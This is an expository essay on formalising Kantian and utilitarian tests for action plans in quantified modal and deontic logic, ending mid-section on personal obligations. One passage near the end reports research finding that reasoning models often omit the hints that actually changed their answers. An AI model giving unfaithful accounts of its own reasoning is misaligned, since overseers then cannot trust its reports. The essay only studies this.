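# Stating ethical rules in quantified modal logic as conditions an action must meet

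## What the method does and the logic needed to read it

Quantified modal logic is a formal language for statements about what must be true, or could be true, of some or all individuals. Since 2018 John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University, soon joined by Thomas Donaldson of the University of Pennsylvania, have used its notation to write ethical principles as conditions that an action must meet. Two of their three principles go back to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that people should act only on principles that everyone could act on. The third is a version of utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the most total good. The three researchers want to check the if-then rules that machines such as autonomous cars follow, but the formulas apply to human decisions in the same way.

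This method states an ethical principle as a formula with blanks for an action and the agent's reasons for it. Filling in the blanks gives a statement about the world, which Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, call a *test proposition*. Whether it is true depends on the facts, and if it is false, the action is unethical. Suppose someone lies whenever a lie would conveniently deceive. One of the Kantian formulas then gives the test proposition that the liar can rationally believe that lies could still deceive people even if everyone with the same reason told them. This is false, because listeners who heard lies at every convenient moment would stop believing them. The lie is therefore unethical, and the evidence against it is about how listeners behave, not anyone's moral opinions.

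### Where the proposal came from

Hooker and Kim first made the proposal in 2018, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They were answering Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, whose software learned ethical rules from the judgments of professional ethicists. Hooker and Kim objected that moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details of a case, that professionals' intuitions are not much better than other people's, and that such a system has no basis for a rule where the experts disagree. They wanted rules that follow from what it is to act for a reason, and wrote three in modal notation.

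Later that year Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, connected the idea to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accord with human values. They called an approach "mimetic" if it copies what people do or approve, and "anchored" if it ties the machine's behaviour to ethical concepts that do not depend on what people do. They suggested a hybrid in which ethical analysis supplies the formula and something like an opinion poll helps settle whether the formula holds. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) worked out this division for all three principles, largely to avoid inferring what ought to be from what is. The 2021 journal version added the name "test proposition" and some remarks on implementation. A companion essay, *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker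 and Kim, 2019), gives the plainest account of the underlying philosophy of action.

### Predicates, quantifiers and plans

A predicate is a description with a gap where a name goes. If Late(x) means "x is late", then Late(anna) means that Anna is late. Four connectives build larger statements from these: ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then"). The quantifier ∀x means "for every x", so ∀x(Late(x) → Runs(x)) means that everyone who is late runs. In the ethical formulas x ranges over agents, so a formula about one person's action can also refer to everyone's actions. The utility formula also contains ∀A′, "for every alternative action", as in "whatever else Anna does, she will miss the train". Logicians call this second-order quantification because A′ ranges over predicates, while x ranges over individuals.

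The arrow ⇒_a is specific to this work. The action plan C(a) ⇒_a A(a) means that agent a takes reasons C to justify doing A. An ordinary if-then doesn't capture this. If Anna runs whenever she is late purely out of habit, Late(anna) → Runs(anna) is true even though she has no action plan. Late(anna) ⇒_anna Runs(anna) means that being late is the reason she would give if asked why she was running. The subscript varies with the agent, so ∀x(C(x) ⇒_x A(x)) means that each agent individually takes C to justify A.

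### Box, diamond, and what an agent can rationally believe

Modal logic adds two operators, □ ("necessarily") and ◇ ("possibly"). Logicians usually explain them with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. For a statement S, □S is true if S holds in every world under consideration, and ◇S is true if S holds in at least one. For example, "bachelors are unmarried" is necessary because it holds in every world, while "it is raining in Pittsburgh" is possible because it holds in some. Each operator can be defined in terms of the other. S is possible exactly when its denial is not necessary, so ◇S is equivalent to ¬□¬S.

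The same pair becomes a logic of duty when we consider only the worlds in which everyone behaves as they should. O(S), "it ought to be that S", is true if S holds in all of those worlds, and Perm(S), "it is permitted that S", is true if S holds in at least one. For example, drivers ought to stop at red lights and may listen to the radio while they wait. O and Perm are called *deontic* operators, from the Greek for duty. Kim and colleagues use neither in their three formulas, whereas Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, keeps permission, prohibition and obligation as operators in the language.

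The formulas contain a box and a diamond about belief. □_a S means that rationality requires a to believe S. ◇_a S means that a can rationally believe S, meaning it is not irrational for a to believe S. Suppose Anna tosses a coin and covers it with her hand. She can rationally believe that it landed heads, and she can rationally believe that it landed tails. Rationality doesn't require either belief, but it does require her to believe that there is a coin under her hand. The diamond is therefore easy to satisfy, since it holds whenever the evidence leaves the matter open.

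In the standard logics of knowledge and belief, □_a S normally means that a knows or believes S. Here it means that reason requires a to believe S, whatever a actually thinks. If a is a gambler who is certain that the next spin will come up red, and S is the claim that it will, □_a S is still false, because reason does not require the gambler to believe S. Hooker and Kim warned of this difference when they introduced the symbols (without subscripts, which came in the next paper).

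The last operator is P. P(S) means that S is physically possible. Travelling faster than light involves no contradiction in terms, yet it is not physically possible, so P is false of it. With P in hand, the formula for the generalization test is readable:

◇_a P( ∀x(C(x) ⇒_x A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

For the liar, let C(x) be "x can conveniently deceive someone by lying" and A(x) be "x lies". The innermost part of the formula joins three claims: everyone has the liar's plan, the liar can still deceive someone by lying, and the liar lies. With P in front, the formula means that all three could physically happen together. With ◇_a in front of that, it means that the liar could rationally believe they could.

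The formula ◇_a(S ∧ T) is a stronger claim than ◇_a S ∧ ◇_a T because it requires that the agent can rationally believe S and T together. Anna, for example, can rationally believe heads and can rationally believe tails, but she cannot rationally believe both at once. Similarly, the liar can easily believe either that everyone might adopt the plan or that a lie told today will work, but the formula requires a single believable situation in which both are true.

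An action fails the test when ◇_a P(…) is false. Then □_a ¬P(…) is true, meaning that rationality requires the agent to believe that the combination is physically impossible. On a strict reading, hardly any action fails, because no law of physics stops people from believing liars forever. The examples give the intended results only if P also covers how people can be expected to react, but the definition uses only the words "physically possible".

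The method is less exact than the symbols suggest. Kim and colleagues state that they define no deductive system and propose no formal semantics; they borrow the notation to formulate the principles more rigorously. Possible worlds therefore help in reading ◇_a but do not define it. Unless a test proposition contains a plain contradiction, no one can derive its truth from axioms, so somebody has to judge what a rational agent in a's position could believe. When the plan is a rule in a machine, Hooker and Kim treat the human programmer, not the machine, as the agent a, so the question is what the programmer could rationally believe.

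### Why passing a test proves so little

A necessary condition for something must hold for that thing to be true, and a sufficient condition guarantees that it is true. Having a ticket is necessary for boarding a flight but not sufficient, since the airline also requires a passport.

Each ethical test has the form "if the plan is ethical, then its test proposition is true". A plan with a false test proposition is therefore unethical, but a true test proposition does not show that the plan is ethical. To conclude that it does would be to read the if-then backwards. Passing all three tests does not show that a plan is ethical either. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the three principles "may not be jointly sufficient", and in 2021 they did not claim that the list was exhaustive.

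These papers call a plan *generalizable* if and only if the formula above is true of it. The "if and only if" defines that word, but it can be misread as giving a sufficient condition for being ethical. Being generalizable is necessary for a plan to be ethical but not sufficient, and many generalizable plans are vicious. For example, a plan to injure someone may work just as well when others act on it too, so a different test is needed to reject it.

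### Acting for reasons, and the universality of reason

Hooker and Kim explain why an action must meet such conditions by first distinguishing action from mere behaviour. Chemistry and biology completely explain a mosquito's bite, and nobody supposes that the mosquito deliberated. A hiccup also has causes, but the person did not choose it for a reason. If the person then holds their breath to stop the hiccups, this has causes in the brain too. But it also has a second explanation, which is that the person finds hiccups annoying, has heard that holding one's breath helps, and thought it worth a try. Hooker and Kim count behaviour as action when it can be explained both by causes and by reasons. Philosophers call this a "dual standpoint" theory, and its modern versions come from Thomas Nagel, Christine Korsgaard and Akeel Bilgrami.

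The reasons here are what the agent would offer to justify the choice, not psychological causes or urges. They do not have to be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain why the agent chose this action.

To get from reasons to ethics, Hooker and Kim add the premise that whether reasons justify an act does not depend on who has them, which they call the *universality of reason*. Anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an act must therefore take them to justify the same act for every agent to whom they apply. If convenience justifies my lie, it also justifies yours. They also hold that in choosing for myself I choose for everyone. Someone who lies for convenience thus adopts a policy of everyone lying when it is convenient. Under that policy, lies would not deceive, so the liar would no longer have that reason to lie. Hooker and Kim are arguing that the liar's reasons fail if we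 assume others act on them too, not that one lie will cause everyone else to lie.

They draw the other two tests from the same premise. If I interfere with your plans for certain reasons, you could conceivably have the same reasons to interfere with mine, so I have endorsed interference with my own plans. This leads to the autonomy test, which requires an action plan to be consistent with the ethical plans of others. Similarly, if I hold that happiness, say, is valuable in itself, I must hold that it is valuable whoever has it. This leads, more loosely, to the utility test, which a plan fails if another available plan passes the other two tests and is expected to produce more total utility.

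The weak point is the step from accepting that reasons would justify anyone to choosing that everyone act on them. A liar can concede without contradiction that anyone in the same position would be equally justified in lying, and still count on most people not to lie. Hooker and Kim can reply that a plan's reasons are sufficient, meaning that the agent has decided to act whenever they apply. If those reasons settle the matter for the agent, and reasons are the same for everyone, then they settle it for everyone. Whether "this would justify anyone" amounts to "let everyone do it" is an old dispute about Kant, and Hooker and Kim refer readers to Onora O'Neill's reconstruction of the argument. The 2021 paper leaves the dispute unresolved and is meant only to show what the principles look like, and how they connect with observation, for someone who accepts them.

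Hooker and Kim also conclude that an unethical act is, strictly speaking, mere behaviour, like a hiccup, and not an action. They reason that ethical principles are just conditions for coherent reasons, and that incoherent reasons explain nothing. This conclusion is hard to believe of someone who lies for convenience, since everyone understands the liar's motives. Most of the method does not depend on it. A reader can accept that a plan is unethical if its test proposition is false, and still think that people carry out such plans on purpose every day. The autonomy test is the exception, because Hooker and Kim use the conclusion there to explain why stopping a thief does not violate the thief's autonomy.

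### The steps in order

1. Write down the action plan: the act, and the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify it.
2. Choose an ethical principle and put the plan into its formula. The result is the test proposition.
3. Gather the facts that bear on whether the test proposition is true. Often these are facts about what people value, believe and do.
4. If the test proposition is false, reject the plan.
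5. If it is true, repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next principle. Leave utility until last, because that test compares the plan only with alternatives that pass the other two.
6. If the plan passes every test, record that no test has rejected it, which is weaker than a finding that it is ethical.

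## Writing the action down together with its reasons

Every test in the method takes the action plan as given, so a mistake in writing the plan down carries through to the verdict. Suppose someone in a department store sees watches in an open case, with no guard or camera nearby, and steals one. In Hooker and Kim's version of this plan, the thief's two reasons are wanting a new watch and being able to get away with stealing one. They require two things of such a list, both about the thief's own reasoning.

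The reasons together must be sufficient, meaning that the thief has decided to steal whenever both hold. If the thief would put the watch back on learning that a shop assistant would lose their job over it, the list is incomplete and should include "nobody will lose their job over this". Each reason must also be necessary, meaning that without it the thief would not necessarily steal. The word "necessarily" is needed because the thief may have a second plan, such as stealing a watch to sell it rather than because they want one.

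In practice, checking a plan means asking about cases that didn't happen. If the thief would still have acted without one of the stated reasons, that reason should be removed. If all the reasons could hold and the thief still not act, the plan is missing something.

### As general as the agent's reasoning

Hooker and Kim add that an action plan must be *maximal*, meaning as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. Let C and D each be a set of conditions joined by "and". The formal condition is:

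If C ⇒_a A is an action plan, and D → C but not C → D, then D ⇒_a A is not an action plan.

Here D is the narrower set, because C holds whenever D does and also in cases where D doesn't. If wanting a watch and being able to steal it safely are enough for the thief, then "wants a watch, can steal it safely, and it is Tuesday" is not the thief's plan, even on a Tuesday. This example only repeats the requirement that each reason be necessary. Maximality is more useful when a condition is relevant but too specific. Kim and colleagues later replaced the watch with "an item on display in a shop", because the thief's justification doesn't depend on the item being a watch.

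Hooker and Kim show what is at stake with an ambulance driver who is stuck in traffic and about to be late for an appointment with the boss. There is no medical emergency, but the driver turns on the siren and lights anyway. The plan seems to have these parts:

- Boss(a): a is late for an appointment with the boss.
- Traffic(a): the traffic is heavy enough to make a late unless a uses the siren and lights.
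- GetAway(a): a can get away with using the siren and lights when there is no emergency.
- Siren(a): a uses the siren and lights.

The narrow plan, Boss(a) ∧ Traffic(a) ∧ GetAway(a) ⇒_a Siren(a), passes the generalization test. Heavy traffic rarely makes ambulance drivers late for appointments with their bosses. Even if all of them used the siren when it did, the driver could rationally believe that the city would do nothing about it.

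Now suppose that on another day the driver is late to pick up the children from day care, because the engine wouldn't start. Would the driver use the siren then? If the driver has no particular reason to treat the two days differently, neither the boss nor the traffic was essential to the first decision. The real reasons were more general:

- Important(a): it is really important for a to be on time.
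- NeedsSiren(a): a will be late without the siren and lights.

GetAway(a) stays as it was. The test proposition for this plan is:

◇_a P( ∀x(Important(x) ∧ NeedsSiren(x) ∧ GetAway(x) ⇒_x Siren(x)) ∧ Important(a) ∧ NeedsSiren(a) ∧ GetAway(a) ∧ Siren(a) )

This is false because if every ambulance driver used the siren whenever it was important to be on time, the city would crack down and monitor its drivers, and GetAway(a) would no longer hold. The general plan therefore fails, although the driver did the same thing in the same traffic.

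The formal condition isn't quite enough to produce this result, because it applies only if the narrow conditions imply the general ones. Being late for the boss doesn't logically imply that being on time is important. The driver must also believe that appointments with the boss are important. Comparing the two plans therefore requires knowing the driver's beliefs as well as the driver's reasons.

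### Tailoring a plan until it passes

Each condition added to a plan makes it cover fewer occasions, so the world changes less when everyone adopts it. With enough detail, almost any plan will pass. Critics of Kant call this the tailoring objection. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, illustrates it with a man who lies for easy money when his name is John Doe. So few people have that name that their lies would leave general trust in what people say intact. Singh, who cites the Kant scholar Patricia Kitcher for the objection, considers ruling out the name as morally irrelevant, but that requires a definition of moral relevance, and Singh leaves the problem to future work.

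Maximality does not require such a definition, only that John Doe himself take his name as a reason. If he would still lie for easy money had his parents called him Richard, then his real plan is to lie for easy money, and that plan fails.

The answer depends on how well we know his reasons. If John Doe insists that he would never lie under another name, we cannot rename him to check. The best available evidence is how he behaves in similar situations, which is what the day-care question asks about the driver. He may also be an eccentric who really believes that the name entitles him to lie. The narrow plan then describes his reasoning correctly, so it satisfies maximality. He even respects the universality of reason, since he would let every other John Doe lie too. Hooker and Kim could reply that a name is not a coherent reason for lying, but they would then need a standard for which reasons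 make sense, and that is close to the definition of relevance that Singh was missing. Maximality therefore rules out plans that misdescribe the agent's reasons, which is surely the more common problem, but not plans whose reasons are merely strange.

An agent can tailor the description of the act as well as the reasons for it. The formal condition compares two plans for the same act A but doesn't specify how to describe A. In Olson's example, someone murders a rival for a job and describes this as destroying a collection of cells. The description is true, and a maxim containing it might satisfy the condition. Olson considers this a serious limitation and reports that the Kantian philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill think choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment. If so, the first step still relies on some of the intuition that Hooker and Kim wanted to remove.

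A plan can also be too general. Derek Parfit objected to Kant's test with what he called mixed maxims, policies that lead to some wrong acts and some good ones. *The mixed maxims objection to Kant* gives the example of increasing one's wealth by every safe means. A shopkeeper with this policy may give correct change because cheating is risky. A test that rejects the policy seems to condemn giving correct change as well. Action plans mostly avoid this problem, because maximality generalizes the reasons but not the act. The shopkeeper's plan for this act is to give correct change whenever that is a safe way to get richer, and everyone could act on that plan.

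### Plans with a goal and plans without one

Kantians disagree about what a maxim contains. Kitcher is among the scholars who trace Kant's use of the word to the philosopher Christian Wolff, for whom a maxim was the major premise of a practical syllogism, a piece of reasoning that ends in an action. "When I am late, I run" is the major premise, "I am late" is the minor premise, and running is the conclusion. The generalization formula has the same three parts: the plan, C(a) and A(a). In Elijah Millgram's description of how recent Kantians reconstruct Kant's test, the maxim is the agent's own understanding of the act and of why to do it. That fits the demand for a true account of the agent's reasons, but it doesn't settle whether the goal must be stated separately.

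| Parts of the maxim | The ambulance driver's version | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances and act | When it is important to be on time, I need the siren and I can get away with it, I use the siren. | Hooker and Kim |
| Circumstances, act and goal | In those circumstances, I use the siren in order to be on time. | O'Neill; Singh |
| Act and goal | I use the siren in order to be on time. | Olson |

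Scharding (2016), in *Crafting Maxims*, also leaves the goal out and proposes the form "In condition C, I do action A."

Leaving out the goal can let a bad plan through. Suppose a needs money and borrows it on a false promise to repay. If C is only "a needs money", the formula tests whether everyone who needs money could make false promises while a needs money and makes one too. This is possible, even though nobody would then lend anything, so the plan passes. If the goal is included, the plan fails, because the promise would no longer bring in the money. Hooker and Kim's form has no separate goal, so C must include "a false promise will get a the money". The requirement that reasons be sufficient should ensure that it does, since hardly anyone would make a false promise they expected to fail. The form therefore works, but whoever writes the plan must remember to ask what the act is supposed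 to achieve.

Olson leaves out circumstances to prevent tailoring. This keeps John Doe's name out of the maxim, but it also leaves no separate place for many facts that matter. In Olson's own example of a permissible act, a surgeon cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life. The patient's willingness is a circumstance, so a maxim made up only of an act and a purpose can include it only in the description of the act, which Olson admits the logic cannot check. Olson plans to look for a safe way to bring circumstances back.

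### Exceptions

Ordinary logic is *monotonic*, meaning that a new fact never removes a conclusion. If the library opens every Monday and today is Monday, then the library is open today, and learning that today is a holiday doesn't undo the inference. In a non-monotonic logic, the new fact can remove the conclusion. Since most moral rules seem to have exceptions, non-monotonic logic looks like the right tool for them. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considered it as one of three ways to interpret Kant's test for use in a machine, along with simple consistency checking and a logic of belief revision. *Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2018) proposed answer set programming, an efficient way to run non-monotonic reasoning on a computer, for cases in which obligations conflict.

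In *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, a position paper in the workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024), Hooker argues that his formulas don't need non-monotonic logic. The test judges an act together with its rationale C, which already contains the circumstances. A different context gives a different C, and so a different test proposition with its own answer, which means no earlier answer has to be withdrawn. He adds that non-monotonic logic describes a process of reasoning, whereas a test proposition only has to state the outcome.

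A case from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, which Sanwoolu (2025) discusses in *Kantian Deontology for AI*, is a good test of this reply. Causing someone pain is wrong. It is not wrong if the pain is a legal punishment for a recognized offence, but it is wrong after all if the court convicted the person unjustly.

An official might carry out sentences for two reasons: a court has imposed the sentence, and nothing suggests that the prisoner is innocent. If proof of innocence turns up, the second reason no longer holds, so the plan doesn't apply. The official then needs a new plan, which must be tested separately. Hooker's reply works well in this case.

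Now imagine an official who carries out whatever the court orders and doesn't care about innocence. The only reason in C is that the court has imposed the sentence. Proof of innocence leaves C unchanged, so it doesn't change the verdict. Adding "the prisoner is innocent" to C would help, but maximality forbids it, because context belongs in C only if the agent treats it as a reason, and this official doesn't treat innocence as a reason for or against anything. The official's plan would probably pass the generalization test, since courts could go on imposing sentences if every official behaved this way. It might still fail the autonomy test, which also depends on the prisoner's plans, whether or not they appear in the official's C.

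Even for the conscientious official, C is sufficient only if it covers everything that would make the official stop, such as a pardon, a forged order or a prisoner who has fallen ill. Nobody can finish that list in advance. AI researchers call this the qualification problem, and it is one of the reasons they developed non-monotonic logics. Hooker is right that the test does not need such a logic once C is complete, but a machine that had to work out C for itself might well need one.

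Sanwoolu's answer to Dancy relies on judgment. Someone who promised Toby $5,000 under duress starts from the maxim of always keeping promises, notices the duress, and revises the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress. The test begins only after this revision. This is a believable account of how people think, but it leaves the choice of relevant facts to judgment, which Hooker and Kim hoped to do without.

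The background facts can also have exceptions. Olson's proof that false promises are impermissible assumes that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. This assumption is too strong because, as Olson acknowledges, citing Powers, promising survives the occasional broken promise. Olson plans to fix this by adding quantifiers for "few" and "most". Hooker and Kim need such quantifiers less because they leave it to a person to judge how others would react.

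### Whose reasons count when a machine acts

For Kim and colleagues, the agent behind an autonomous ambulance is again a human, the designer of its software, so the conditions in the code are not necessarily the reasons in C. Suppose the code has one rule for appointments with the boss, another for day care and another for the dentist, and each situation is rare enough for its rule to pass the test alone. If the designer wrote all these rules because it is useful to be on time, the plan to test is the single general one behind them. Hooker and Kim suggest that a machine could likewise explain its actions by citing the maximal plan that generates the particular rule, but they leave it to people to identify those plans.

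Hooker reads the arrow differently in a 2024 paper, where C(x) ⇒_x A(x) means that x, such as a self-driving car, will perform A when C holds. Hooker assumes that C gives the most general conditions for doing so. This reading is easier to check, because anyone can find the conditions in the rule base, but it again allows tailored rules. If a rule applies only to users called John Doe, then having that name is part of the most general condition under which the machine acts. To detect the tailoring, we have to ask why the designer included the name. That may be hard to answer in a large program, since several people may have worked on the same rule for different reasons.

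A neural network has no such rules to read. Kim and colleagues require the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions to be rule-based, though they mention that one can derive rules that approximate a trained network and perhaps test those. These rules summarize what the network does, but the designer never wrote them or took their conditions to justify anything. The designer decided to train and release the network, and the reasons for that decision, such as good test results, reveal very little about why the network turns on a siren.

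McDonald (2022) objected in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* that a machine applying these principles would have to understand which conditions an agent takes to justify an act, and that no machine could yet do this. Language models now readily give accounts of an agent's reasons, but a plausible account can still differ from the agent's own. Sanwoolu told Google's Gemini that a man called Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for his maxim. Gemini suggested that Harry uses the oven even though it wastes energy, and rejected that maxim. When Sanwoolu asked for other possibilities, it suggested that Harry uses whatever appliances he has, which it said would probably fail, and that he can't afford a better oven, which it called "trickier". All three fit what Sanwoolu had said about Harry. Choosing between them would have required knowing whether Harry would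 use a better oven if he could afford one.

A model's account of its own reasons may be false. Researchers call a model's written reasoning *faithful* if it reports what led to the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Both models are from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

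In the terms of this method, those models often acted on a condition that was missing from the plan they reported. Chen and colleagues could tell because the answer changed when they removed the hint. This is the day-care question again, but answered from the model's behavior instead of its report. The same technique could show which conditions make a network turn on a siren, but that would not make those conditions anyone's reasons. No designer took "there is a hint" to justify an answer, so if the designer is the agent, that condition is in nobody's action plan, and the tests as Hooker and Kim wrote them don't apply to it.

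## Choosing the logic and deciding where the "ought" goes

A logician can write "Jones ought to help his neighbours" as O(Helps(jones)), where the operator O means "ought". Rules of inference then apply directly to obligations, and one obligation can follow from another. Hooker, Kim and Donaldson instead leave "ought" out of their formulas. Their generalization formula is only about what an agent can rationally believe. They add the ethical requirement in English, by stating that a plan is ethical only if the formula is true of it.

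Kim and colleagues still place their work in the tradition of deontic logic, the study of reasoning about obligation and permission. As far as they know, Selmer Bringsjord and his collaborators were the first to use deontic logic to represent philosophers' ethical principles. But Kim and colleagues take almost nothing from its formal systems. Comparing their approach with the best-known of these systems shows what they gave up and which problems they avoided.

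### Obligation as an operator

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), logicians cite and study *standard deontic logic* more than any other system in the field. It adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic:

- Axiom K: O(S → T) → (O(S) → O(T)). If it ought to be that S brings T with it, and S ought to hold, then T ought to hold.
- Axiom D: O(S) → ¬O(¬S). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
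- Necessitation: if S is a theorem, so is O(S).

As before, O(S) is true if S holds in all the worlds where everyone behaves as they should. But each world w now has its own set of these acceptable worlds, in which people meet every obligation that holds at w. Axiom D holds because this set must contain at least one world, and S and ¬S cannot both be true there, so they cannot both be obligatory at w. The world w need not be in its own set, so O(S) does not imply S, and people can break their obligations.

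O quantifies over all acceptable worlds, so it can also be replaced with ordinary predicate logic. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) does this for a language about changing situations, where the door ought to be locked if it is locked in every situation acceptable from the present one.

Including O in the language lets us derive obligations. It also lets us state permissions, because Perm(S) is ¬O(¬S). The test propositions allow neither, but Kim and colleagues do reach an "ought" in one example, where a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. They reject the plan of not braking and conclude that the driver should brake, adding that the other tests are unnecessary because only one plan is left. This inference assumes that the driver has only two plans and that at least one of them is ethical. In standard deontic logic, axiom D rules out a situation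 in which both braking and not braking are forbidden. No one has shown that the three tests rule this out, so a driver might face a situation in which every available plan fails.

Axiom D, however, rules out conflicting obligations. Suppose Anna has promised one friend that she will meet Jones and another that she won't. If both promises bind her, we have O(Meets) and O(¬Meets), which the axiom makes a contradiction. Dropping the axiom doesn't help much, because the rest of the logic still combines the two into O(Meets ∧ ¬Meets). A contradiction implies everything, so every statement becomes obligatory. With test propositions, we can reject both plans without anything else following.

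K and necessitation also make every logical consequence of an obligation obligatory. If Anna ought to post a letter, then she ought to post it or burn it, and she could apparently meet that second obligation by burning it. If Jones ought to help Smith, whom thieves have robbed, then it ought to be that thieves have robbed Smith. Some logicians defend the inference and explain away its oddness, while others weaken the logic. Goranko (2020) argues that the standard systems made some of the problems of formalizing normative reasoning worse by producing so many puzzles of this kind.

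Jørgensen's dilemma is an older worry about whether "ought" sentences can be true or false at all. If they can't, it is unclear how one could follow from another. A common reply distinguishes a norm from the statement that the norm is in force, and applies logic only to the statement. Kim and colleagues do not need a reply for their formulas, because "the liar can rationally believe that lies would still work" is not an "ought" sentence, but they do need one for the English sentence that connects the formula to ethics.

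### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963, Roderick Chisholm published the most damaging puzzle for standard deontic logic, which concerns what people should do after breaking an obligation. Let G be "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and T be "Jones tells them he is coming".

1. It ought to be that Jones goes: O(G).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(G → T).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬G → O(¬T).
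4. He doesn't go: ¬G.

The four sentences describe a possible situation, and none of them follows from the others. But (1) and (2) imply O(T) by axiom K, while (3) and (4) imply O(¬T), and axiom D rules out having both.

The translation looks suspicious because O comes before the "if" in (2) and after it in (3), but giving both the same form would make one of them redundant. If we write (3) as O(¬G → ¬T), it follows from (1). Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" is trivially true in all of them. If we instead write (2) as G → O(T), it follows from (4), because an if-then statement with a false first part is true.

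Most logicians concluded that an ordinary if-then and a one-place O cannot express the third sentence. *Dyadic* deontic logic therefore has an operator with two places. O(T | S) means that T ought to hold given S, and on an early and influential semantics it is true if T holds in all the best worlds where S does. We can rank Jones's options from best to worst:

1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
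3. He stays at home and doesn't say he is coming.
4. He stays at home but says he is coming.

The best world of all is one where he goes, so O(G) is true. Among worlds where he goes, the best is one where he tells them, so O(T | G) is true. Among worlds where he stays at home, the best is one where he says nothing, so O(¬T | ¬G) is true. All three statements are consistent with his staying at home, and they are independent of one another. For instance, if we swap the last two options in the ranking, only O(¬T | ¬G) becomes false.

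But now it is hard to get practical advice out of the third sentence. Jones is staying at home, and given that he stays, he ought to say nothing, but it doesn't follow that he ought unconditionally to say nothing. O(T) is still true, since he tells them in the best world. Some logicians allow the inference only once the condition is settled, for example because the last bus has gone. Others allow it whenever the condition is true, and they have to deal with an example from James Forrester: if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If he is going to kill her, it follows on their view that he ought to kill her gently, although he could still refrain.

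Singh's automated version of Kant's test builds on a dyadic logic. Hooker and Kim's action plans also have a condition, but C(a) ⇒_a A(a) means that agent a takes C(a) to justify A(a), not that the best worlds where C(a) holds are ones where A(a) holds. Chisholm's contradiction can't arise for these plans because "when I would rather stay in, I don't go" and "when I am not going, I say nothing" have separate test propositions, neither of which states an obligation. However, no formula expresses the connection between the two plans, which is that Jones should say nothing because he is already doing something worse than going.

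### Obligations as necessary conditions

Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found a way to define O with the ordinary box, "necessarily". Let d mean "all demands are met". Then:

O(S) is defined as □(d → S)

In words, S is obligatory if meeting all demands necessarily involves S. The only axiom needed beyond a basic modal logic is ◇d, meaning that it is possible to meet all demands. Axiom D follows from it, because if S and ¬S were both obligatory, meeting all demands would involve a contradiction and d would be impossible. The axiom also ensures that O(S) implies ◇S, the principle that "ought" implies "can". The definition yields exactly the theorems of standard deontic logic, unless the modal logic makes □S imply S. In that case it also yields O(O(S) → S), the principle that obligations ought to be fulfilled, which standard deontic logic does not prove.

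This works well as mathematics but is less convincing as an explanation of what obligation is. If "all demands are met" just means that everyone has fulfilled their obligations, the definition is circular.

Still, d → S means "all demands are met only if S", so the definition turns every obligation into a necessary condition of compliance. This is the same "only if" that connects a test proposition to ethics, and it suggests a way of bringing Hooker and Kim's principles into a deontic logic. Let Plan(a) mean that a adopts a certain plan, and let Test(a) be the plan's test proposition. O(Test(a)) is obviously wrong, since the liar has no duty to keep lies believable. A better attempt is:

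O(Plan(a) → Test(a))

Now suppose the evidence shows that Test(a) is false. We would like to conclude O(¬Plan(a)), that a ought not to adopt the plan, but this doesn't follow. Test(a) is false in our world and might still be true in some acceptable world, say one where listeners are endlessly trusting, and a could adopt the plan there without breaking any demand. One remedy is to consider only worlds where listeners behave as they do in ours, so that Test(a) is false in all of them. A simpler remedy is to move the O:

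¬Test(a) → O(¬Plan(a))

The prohibition follows in one step from this and the fact that Test(a) is false. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) also prefers to put the operator in the conclusion when formalizing conditional duties. The formula seems the most faithful translation of "the plan is ethical only if its test proposition is true", and it keeps the factual and ethical parts separate, as Hooker and Kim want.

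### "Everyone ought to" and "it ought to be that everyone"

So far O has been impersonal, while Hooker and Kim's tests are about what a particular agent may do. McNamara (2004) makes Anderson and Kanger's definition personal by letting d mean that all the demands on one person, John Doe, are met. To state general rules we also need quantifiers, and the position of O relative to them matters.

Suppose Anna and Ben are looking after a baby, and one of them has to stay in. In some acceptable worlds Anna stays, and in others Ben does. If ∃x means "for some x", then O(∃x Stays(x)) is true, because every acceptable world has somebody who stays. But ∃x O(Stays(x)) is false, because neither Anna nor Ben stays in every acceptable world.

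The order of ∀x and O makes no difference if O is impersonal and the same people exist in every world. ∀x O(F(x)) and O(∀x F(x)) then both mean that each person does F in each acceptable world. But it ought to be that everyone in the house gets fed, even though the baby has no obligation to get fed. To specify whose obligation it is, we write O_x(S) to mean that S is an obligation of x.

Now suppose that Anna and Ben each owe half of the rent and have no other obligations.

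| World | Anna pays her half | Ben pays his half | Who has met their obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | both |
| 2 | yes | no | Anna |
| 3 | no | yes | Ben |
| 4 | no | no | neither |

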